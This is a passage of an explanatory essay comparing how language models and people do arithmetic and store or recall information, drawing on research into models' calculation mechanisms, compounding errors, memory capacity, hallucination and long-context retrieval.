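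An emulation of an accountant's brain would have a memory as unreliable as the accountant's. A backup file would record the state of every simulated synapse, but the emulation could not find an invoice number by looking through the file, any more than the accountant could find it in a brain scan. The operators could restart a copy saved just after the emulation read the invoice. That copy would remember the number as well as the accountant would just after reading it, which is an advantage over a living person but still far short of exact storage.

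A neural network also has to learn arithmetic. Mohsenvand tested a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on all 2,446 single steps that pencil-and-paper arithmetic requires, such as adding one column of digits with a carry, with the digits shown as images. Before any special training, the model got 12 steps right, all of which only required copying a digit. With eight solved examples in the prompt, it got 158 of 2,380 right. The unfamiliar format probably explains part of the failure, but performing more than a billion hardware operations for each token did not help the model do these steps.

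Mohsenvand then trained a small set of additional parameters, about 1.2 per cent of the model's size, and with them the model got every step right. Learning can therefore supply abilities that the hardware does not, and the largest models have already learned a good deal. In the same paper, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 217 of 220 long sums and products. Such a set of additional parameters is a modest example of the skill modules that Sotala imagined, although it works only with the model it was trained on.

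The remaining design has an arithmetic unit built into the network, as Dietz and Klakow did with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A neural network works in layers, each passing lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next. One trained component extracts the two numbers and the operation from an early layer's hidden states. An ordinary calculator routine computes the result, and another trained component writes it back into the network. On a test with numbers of up to five digits, the model got 99 per cent of multiplications right. A comparison model with the same number of additional parameters but no calculator got 22 per cent.

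The calculator was exact from the start, so Dietz and Klakow trained only the connections on either side of it. Because Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, the place value of the first group depends on how long the number is. When they lined numbers up from the right, as people do on paper, the system often failed to learn anything useful, but it worked once they lined them up from the left. The calculator also handles only ten digits, so the accountant's 20-digit answer would not fit.

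Even with a wired-in calculator, the network therefore still has to learn when a calculation is needed, which numbers to send and how to use the result. It may also have to learn not to estimate the answer itself. Dietz and Klakow tried a version in which information could bypass the calculator, and it was less accurate overall. They suspect that the network's own rough arithmetic interfered.

### Could a designer simply fix the flaw?

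Several commenters on the forum post thought the problem was easy to solve. One wrote that if a developer published an AI that was poor at arithmetic, "someone else can just write a version without that flaw". Another expected most AIs to have direct access to a mathematical co-processor, a separate circuit for calculation. The AI would need to understand the circuit's output, but not how the circuit worked.

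This is a good argument that AI as a whole would not stay bad at arithmetic for long, since only one competent developer needs to fix the problem. It is less persuasive about any particular system, because it assumes that the developer can get numbers out of the mind and put results back in. A calculator needs its inputs in a definite form, and a mind may not represent 3,540,675,445 in one place or in the same way each time.

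For language models, the assumption looks reasonable. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) reports that simple programs trained on a model's hidden states could predict the running totals of a long addition, digit by digit. When the prompt told the model to ignore the sum and answer "apple", the early layers still represented the arithmetic, but predictions from later layers were much less accurate.

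Designers can also take the numbers from the text instead of from the network. *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues, 2024) used a model's hidden states only to choose the operation and to decide when to use the result, while a conventional program picked the numbers out of the text. The system made no errors on 9,000 problems, including multiplications of seven-digit numbers, and the researchers did not have to change the language model itself. However, the numbers have to appear in the text, so this method cannot pass the calculator a figure that the accountant's replacement has worked out but not yet written down.

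A more thorough approach changes how the model represents numbers from the start. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* proposes giving each number a single token based on the binary format that computer hardware uses. Small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. They still had to learn the operations, but no longer had to assemble each number from several tokens.

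Adding a skill to a model can damage its other skills. An early version of Mohsenvand's additional parameters reduced the model's accuracy at following instructions by 16.4 percentage points. Mohsenvand solved this with a switch that turns the new parameters off and restores the original model exactly. Dietz and Klakow's connections can also learn not to affect other tasks, though Dietz and Klakow tested this only on tasks that were easy to tell apart from arithmetic.

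An emulation would be harder to fix, but perhaps not as hard as it seems. Its operators could read the state of any simulated neuron, which nobody can do with a living brain. They might not understand what they saw, but they could train a program to interpret it, much as Dietz and Klakow trained a component to decode Llama's hidden states using examples with known answers. Sotala similarly suggests making thousands or even millions of copies of a digital mind, trying a different modification on each and keeping the ones that work. For an emulated accountant, the operators could ask copies to think of known numbers until a program learned to recognize them. Writing an answer back so that the accountant simply knew it would probably be harder. Displaying it on a simulated screen would be easy, but the accountant would then only have the equivalent of an ordinary calculator.

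Trial and error suits arithmetic better than memory, because a program can generate unlimited arithmetic problems and check every answer. Dietz and Klakow suggest replacing their calculator with a look-up table so that a model could consult a database without writing anything out, but the model would have to produce the right key. If the key were a reference number, training would be as straightforward as it is for arithmetic. But the accountant is more likely to look for "the invoice the client was annoyed about in the spring", and somebody would have to decide which record matches that description before a system could learn to find it.

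## How neural networks learn to calculate, and how well they do it

Language models are the first large test of whether a general learner running on a computer becomes good at arithmetic. A model that writes out intermediate steps still counts as unaided, because it produces the steps itself.

Neural networks have quickly become better at multiplication. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, got 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right and only 4 per cent of four-digit ones (Dziri and colleagues, 2023, cited in Patil, Kumar and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026). When Mohsenvand compared ten models in October 2026, the three strongest made no mistakes in multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits. The models improved because they learned more and made better use of written steps.

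### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", components that each tend to respond to something a person can describe, such as a number ending in 9. They then identified the features that led to the answer and checked this by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

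Given 36 + 59, the model estimates the answer and computes its last digit at the same time. On one pathway, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The last-digit pathway resembles the addition table that people memorize at school. The other pathway is unlike anything schools teach, and the model does not carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, its output described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from how it learned to do them. An AI accountant could therefore give a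 client the right total but describe the calculation incorrectly.

The model also uses the same features outside arithmetic exercises. The "6 plus 9" feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation that began at minute 6 was due to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995 (the volume number plus 1959). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The model also completed (4 + 5) × 3 with 27, using 9 as an intermediate result without writing it down. So the model had learned addition as a general-purpose component and could detect when a text required it. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

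How can a network that handles lists of numbers represent 36 in a way that makes such sums easy? Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round in circles, like the hands of clocks that run at different speeds. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at the angle 2π*n*/*T*. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, which it can do with multiplications and additions, as in the school formula

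cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On the circle with period 10, the number 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On a circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95. A slight error on this circle could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but the circle with period 10 would then correct the last digit. This would fit the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the two groups studied different models.

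Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm. In one model, layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 used it to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with only 9 adjustable numbers described the model's hidden states better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, sorted single neurons by the simple rules they seemed to follow. For example, one neuron makes the outputs 5, 05 and 005 more likely, and the researchers classed it as responding both to a pattern in the result and to results between 4 and 6. The model gets the right answer when many such rules, each unreliable by itself, favour the same output. The researchers worked mostly on Llama models, with answers short enough to fit in one token. The helices and the rules may be the same mechanism described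 at different scales, or different models may have learned different methods.

These methods affect the kinds of mistakes networks make. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplications. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong near the right-hand end of the answer, the wrong digit was usually still odd or even like the correct one. A network that represents numbers on circles could plausibly make this mistake, because a circle with period 2 records whether a number is odd or even. Wrong digits further left in these models' answers were more often off by one, as if the model had mishandled a carry. People instead tend to give the answer to a neighbouring problem in the times table.

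### Why long multiplication is harder

Each digit of a long product depends on many pairs of digits in the question. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set this out as follows. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits. For each column *k*, add up all the products of one digit from each factor whose positions sum to *k*, and then add the carry from the column before:

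tₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ for all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁.

The answer's digit in that column is the last digit of tₖ, and the new carry rₖ is tₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the ones column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carry of 1, which is 4, so the answer is 408.

In the accountant's ten-digit multiplication, the tenth digit from the right depends directly on ten of the hundred one-digit products, and on another 45 through the carries. Language models also normally write numbers from left to right, so they have to work out the carries before they write the first digit. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of the question changes the first digit of the answer.

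A model also has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this. It passes its hidden states through them once per token, whether it is multiplying 7 × 8 or two ten-digit numbers. Even one simple step of a calculation can take up most of the layers. When Mohsenvand trained a 24-layer model to carry out single steps of long multiplication, it settled on the digit at around layer 20. Changing the hidden states after that layer changed the digit in all 80 cases, while the same change at layer 15 or earlier never did.

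*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that ran into this limit. Asked for 983 × 43, it split the problem into parts, multiplied the single digits correctly and appended the right number of zeros. The format of its training examples then required it to sum as many as nine terms in one step, which it failed to do. It could add two numbers almost perfectly but scored zero on multi-digit multiplication.

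Bai and colleagues tested whether this is a limit on what such networks can do or only on what they learn. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole answers. A network with 12 layers did no better. Both networks quickly learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never learned the middle ones, which depend on the most products of digits.

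The researchers then trained the same two-layer network on examples that included the working. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens of working, until only the question and the answer remained. The final network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing down any steps. Its first layer stored one-digit products at the positions of earlier tokens, and its second layer collected the ones it needed, rather as a person collects partial products from a sheet of paper. In another version, the researchers left out the working but rewarded the network for keeping track of tₖ, and it got 99 per cent right.

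Two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but a two-layer network doesn't learn the method through ordinary training. This supports the forum author's suspicion that learning systems, like people, may end up with poor methods for simple operations. It also shows that a network may need only a little help to learn a better one. A larger model can do better with ordinary training. Bai and colleagues cite one with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent accuracy after training on arithmetic.

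*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that related digits are far apart only because numbers are written in a single line. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But a person had to choose the grid, and a language model receives an invoice as a line of text. The result shows that a designer can make multiplication very easy for a network, but not that a general learner would find the same layout.

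Patil and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested seven models, with between 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, on adding up many one-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30 products. Because size made no difference, they concluded that the architecture imposes a hard limit on working memory. That looks too strong, because the seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 can multiply two 20-digit numbers, which takes 400 one-digit products. Models can also sometimes avoid the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added as many as 300 copies of the same number by treating the sum as a multiplication.

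### What writing out the steps changes

When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back as it produces later tokens, so it doesn't have to fit the whole calculation into one pass through its layers. A model with 24 layers that writes 100 tokens of working can apply 2,400 layers in sequence, and it can write more for a harder problem. The partial results also stay in the text, so the model doesn't have to keep them all in its hidden states.

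Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much written-out reasoning helps models add. They gave models a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words, then asked for the total value of a series of those words. When the models had to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with roughly 670 billion and a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six values. With written-out reasoning, the longest series that a model could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time was 2,176 values for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

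Adding a list of numbers doesn't require so many steps in a row. Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer with a fixed number of layers could in theory do much of the work in parallel, so models may eventually learn to answer such questions directly. They therefore also tested models on multiplying series of two-by-two matrices (grids of numbers), which probably can't be done with a fixed number of layers. The models could not multiply even two matrices without writing out the steps, but did much better when they wrote them out.

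Written reasoning matters more for multiplication than for addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that models were excellent at addition with or without long reasoning, but that those without it were very poor at multiplication and division. A single calculation can take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning.

Models that write only the answer also fail at addition when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked the leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write just the answer. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and all got much worse as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

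In one kind of mistake, the model lines the numbers up wrongly. It might add 555,555 and 123,456 as if the first were 5,555,550. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it made fewer errors when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no group incomplete. The other kind occurs in columns where a carry is a close call. If the digits add up to 9, the model may carry a 1 when it shouldn't, and if they add up to 10, it may fail to carry. Bie and colleagues found that these errors were roughly independent of each other. If a model gets each close call wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting a sum with *n* close calls right is (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close calls, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that got 1 per cent of them wrong would get 86 per cent of such sums right.

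By late 2026 the strongest models didn't fail this way until the numbers were much longer. Mohsenvand gave each model 220 problems, 20 at each length, and let it write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. These are the results for the three leading models.

| Problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits | All right | All right | All right |
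| Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits (40 problems) | 37 right | 36 right | 27 right |
| All other sums, from 10 digits up | All right | All right | All right |

A computer program would add two 1,000-digit numbers without error, so the mistakes suggest that the models did these sums themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol had not run out of tokens, and its three wrong answers looked just like its right ones, so a user would have had no warning of the errors.

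In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, models do seven multiplications five times each, ranging from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. *LLM Mental Math* describes this as a major improvement over May 2025.

Some models still do worse. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10 of the 35 right. In Mohsenvand's test, five models with openly available parameters got between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems right, and failed mostly because they ran out of tokens. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* reports accuracy close to zero for many models when the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits exceeds 100. For two five-digit numbers without zeros, this product is exactly 100.

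Writing out steps can even make a model less accurate if it cannot carry them out. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in Mohsenvand's comparison, got 23 of the 220 problems right when it answered directly and 3 when it wrote out its reasoning.

### How errors add up

Getting a single sum right is not enough for an accountant, who may have to add up a thousand invoices without a slip. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never notices or corrects them. The chance of getting through *t* steps without an error is pᵗ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

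0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37 per cent.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level *s*. The answer is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent it has the same chance of completing 693, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,900. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore lets it do a task ten times as long with the same odds of success, though the improvement may look trivial on a test of single sums. To process 1,000 invoices without an error 99 times out of 100, a model would need to get about 99.999 per cent of them right.

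Real models' error rates rise after the first step. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word at a time and asked for the running total after each, with no written reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was still correct less than half the time after 15 steps. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 per cent a step to produce this result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first step.

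The researchers suspected that a model's earlier mistakes led it to make more. To test this, they edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at step 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. A likely explanation is that these models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so a text full of wrong sums leads to more wrong sums. People, by contrast, normally get better at a repetitive task with practice.

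Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training rewards completing the task more than continuing the text plausibly. They also note that these models drop their earlier reasoning from the record, so they work on each step afresh. Taking a majority vote among many direct answers, with the same total number of tokens, helped much less than reasoning did.

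Their figure for GPT-5 indicates roughly how reliable the best models had become by 2025. If GPT-5 had an 80 per cent chance of adding 2,176 values correctly, and its errors were independent, it made about one uncorrected error every 9,800 steps. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one every 540 steps.

Tests alone cannot establish that a model will never make a mistake. In Mohsenvand's comparison, each of the three leading models got all 180 problems right when the two longest kinds of sum are left out, but a model that was wrong 1.6 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that. Mohsenvand also proved that if each step of a calculation can depend on all the steps written before it, a network can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem. By contrast, engineers can check the design of an ordinary multiplying circuit once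 and rely on it for every input.

### Unaided models and unaided people

How a model compares with a person depends on whether both may write out their working. If neither may, the person has to calculate in their head and the model has to answer straight away. Both are then good at small problems and bad at large ones. The model is far quicker, giving a short answer in a fraction of a second, and it can add longer numbers than almost anyone could without paper. The models of 2025 had no such clear lead at multiplication, and trained mental calculators could beat them on accuracy.

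When both can write out their working, the strongest models are now much more accurate than people. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 one-digit products. A person who got each product right 99 per cent of the time would get all 400 right in about 2 per cent of attempts, even with no mistakes in the additions. The three leading models got every such problem right. The gap is similar for long sums. Players of the phone arithmetic game got at least 1.6 per cent of even the easiest one-digit additions wrong. At that rate, they would have about a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 in a row correctly. An accountant working carefully on paper would do better, but would need an error rate more than a hundred times lower than the players' to match GPT-5's one error in 9,800 steps.

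Models do not have such a large advantage in speed. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used 115 tokens to add two one-digit numbers, which would take 1.2 seconds. The phone players took about 3.4 seconds for 7 + 8. When adding numbers of one to ten digits, the models in the same paper averaged 2,702 tokens, or 27 seconds, which is no faster than a person with a pencil. A calculation that needs 5,000 to 30,000 tokens would take 50 seconds to five minutes. The world record holder multiplies two five-digit numbers in about five seconds.

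On larger problems the model is faster again. It would use up Mohsenvand's limit of 32,768 tokens in less than six minutes, while a person working at the phone players' speed would need around twenty minutes just for the 400 one-digit products needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers.

This evidence supports faul_sname's prediction that machines would far outdo people at arithmetic. faul_sname was thinking mainly of machines using calculators and programming, but the best language models have become much more accurate than people even without these tools.

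Logos01 was right that a mind doesn't inherit its computer's abilities, and Qwen3.5-0.8B is still worse at arithmetic than most adults. But a human-level AI may be more likely than a person to be good at arithmetic, because a model can train on far more examples than a child could work through and can keep an exact written record of its steps. It has these advantages because it is a learner that runs on a computer, even without access to the computer's multiplying circuits.

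The strongest models still use a lot of computation to be accurate. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so writing 5,000 to 30,000 tokens takes between 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is roughly what the record holder's brain uses to multiply two five-digit numbers, and about a quadrillion times what a processor needs.

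## How much a neural network stores and how reliably it recalls

Good methods help less with memory than with arithmetic, so the amount a network can hold matters more for memory. A model that fails to recall 7 × 8 can still calculate it by adding eights, but it cannot work out a forgotten invoice number, because nothing else it has learned implies that number.

A language model keeps the facts in its parameters from one conversation to the next. It loses the text in its context window when a conversation ends, unless somebody saves that text elsewhere or trains the model on it.

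### Facts stored in the parameters

To measure how much the parameters can hold, researchers train models on made-up data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, main subject and employer. There were 200 possible birth cities, so specifying one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If a trained model gives the right city a probability *p*, it has stored about

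log₂ 200 + log₂ p bits.

A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/200, which is chance, has stored nothing about it. At a probability of one half the model has stored 6.6 bits, and at a probability of 1 it has stored all 7.6. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) runs the same test on networks that reuse their layers, and gives a figure of about 47.6 bits for a whole biography, excluding the name.

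Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many shapes and sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored half as much. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a million biographies takes about 24 million parameters. The models could use the facts to answer questions, such as when a person was born, and not just repeat the training sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

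In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much a model had memorized by how many fewer bits it takes to write down the strings with the model than without it. As they added training data, the total a model memorized rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models that used 16-bit numbers. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83.

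When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized details until they were full and then began to learn general patterns instead. Large models inevitably fill up, because they are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens, so it cannot have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text word for word.

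Capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on very small networks that had to memorize random labels and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Real training conditions are also worse than those in these experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk. With a marker in front of the useful text, like the name of a reliable website, they stored half as much. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

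Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although Li cites an estimate that the general ability of models of a given size doubles about every three and a half months.

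According to Li, a network can find a more compact way to reason but cannot compress a fact that can't be derived from other facts. If a university could plausibly date from any of about 500 years, storing its founding year takes about 9 bits, however good the network is. A model therefore needs more parameters to know more obscure facts, but it doesn't need to use all of them for every token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token, and these lost less than a quarter of their storage capacity.

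### A trillion parameters and a brain

At the rates measured by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Morris and colleagues, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 × 10¹² to 3.6 × 10¹² bits. This is thousands of times Landauer's estimate for a person, but much less than synapse-based estimates of what the brain could hold.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) made one such estimate in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, using electron-microscope images of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. In a few places, one nerve fibre connected twice to the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size would show how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

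The paired synapses were nearly identical. Synapses in general varied in size by a factor of 60, and Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range included at least 26 distinguishable sizes. Since log₂ 26 is about 4.7, a synapse could store about 4.7 bits. The calculation relies on only 17 pairs from three rats and assumes that human synapses are similar. Nowinski (2024) points out in *On human nanoscale synaptome* that published counts of human synapses also vary widely. The table uses 10¹⁴, which is towards the low end.

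| What the estimate measures | Bits | Times Landauer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| What a person retains from a lifetime (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 1 |
| Facts in a trillion parameters, at 2 bits each (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 × 10¹² | 2,000 |
| Random strings in a trillion parameters, at 3.6 bits each (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 × 10¹² | 3,600 |
| States of 10¹⁴ synapses, at 4.7 bits each (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 470,000 |

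The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. The synapse figure counts the states that the brain's connections could be in. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read out this much information, but that a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. The equivalent figure for the model is the size of its parameter file, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits per parameter. The model can use only about a fifth of that to memorize data. Landauer instead estimated how much people actually retain.

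The accountant's clients care about what the accountant can recall, so the fairest comparison is between Landauer's estimate and the biography test. Landauer considered ordinary life, while the models in the biography test were trained under ideal conditions, but the gap between the results is wide enough to allow for this difference. Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply that a model trained on mostly junk text, with 100 exposures to each fact, would store only 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would still hold 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or fifty times Landauer's figure.

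The models for which Morris and colleagues list capacities have at most about 7 million parameters, so applying the same rate to a trillion parameters is a big extrapolation. Li's results give the extrapolation some support, since factual recall was still improving among models with more than a trillion parameters.

Tests of general knowledge also suggest that the largest models can recall far more facts than any one person. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) contains difficult factual questions about law, health, business, engineering, software and the humanities. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 per cent correctly. Few people could come close to that from memory outside their own field.

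### Invented facts

People often know when they have forgotten something. A language model that lacks a fact may instead make up a plausible one, which researchers call a hallucination. For an accountant this is worse than forgetting, because an invented invoice number looks just like a real one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to training and grading. A model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. If it has no way to tell a true statement from similar false ones, it will sometimes produce a false one. Most tests then reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a probability *q* of being right gains *q* points on average by guessing, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average gain from guessing is

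q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

and guessing pays only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis scores models in this second way, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69 per cent of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its equivalent rate is only 11 per cent. These two figures imply that it got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 4.6 per cent wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore recalls more facts than Carbon but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers.

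Models have improved a great deal in a year. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, each with 39 per cent right. Grok 4 got about 39 per cent of all the questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 49 per cent. The questions haven't become easier since then, because the current version leaves out those that too many models could answer.

A developer can also make a model invent fewer answers by training it to decline more often, though it may then give fewer correct answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower.

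Progress has been slower in some practical tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for computer code and checked whether the software packages they mentioned existed. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024, which had a rate of 3.6 per cent in an earlier study. An attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for people to install it.

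The best models may now be about as good as a careful person at answering "I don't know" when they lack the answer. Some models that store more facts are still worse at it.

### Text in the context window

Text in the context window stays there exactly as the user entered it, and the model can refer to any part of it each time it writes a token. Using the window is therefore more like having a document open than remembering it.

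The best models can now find and copy text from very long documents almost perfectly. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to reproduce the answer to a specified one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent on those of up to a million. Half a million tokens is about as long as four novels. Models are far better at this kind of recall than people, including memory champions.

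Models have nearly the opposite strengths to people, who recognize things much more easily than they reproduce them. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) gave a language model several classic experiments on human memory. The model tended to make the same sorts of mistakes as people when it had to say whether an item had been on a list, but it was almost perfect at recalling the items.

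Finding something by its meaning is harder than finding an exact match. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash could find the documents in a collection that were relevant to a question. The model's first choice was right 95.0 per cent of the time with 500 documents, but only 16.2 per cent with 10,000. An AI accountant might therefore easily find an invoice by its number but miss one described only as the invoice a client had complained about.

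Longer texts also make models more likely to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model was 10.4 percentage points less accurate on the longer ones. When asked about people or things the documents never mentioned, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer 42 per cent of the time at the shorter length and 54 per cent at the longer. One model did not get worse, so the decline isn't inevitable.

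Special designs can extend the window much further. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that considers only the relevant parts of its stored text. Its score for answering questions fell by only 8.8 per cent as the text grew from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 5,000 hours to finish the longest text.

### Keeping track of changes

An accountant often needs a figure that isn't written anywhere, such as the balance of an account after hundreds of payments, refunds and corrections. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested this sort of memory with simple games. In one, the text describes balls hidden under cups on many tables and a long series of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls end up. In another, the text describes coins being added, removed and swapped between piles, and the model has to track how many are in each pile.

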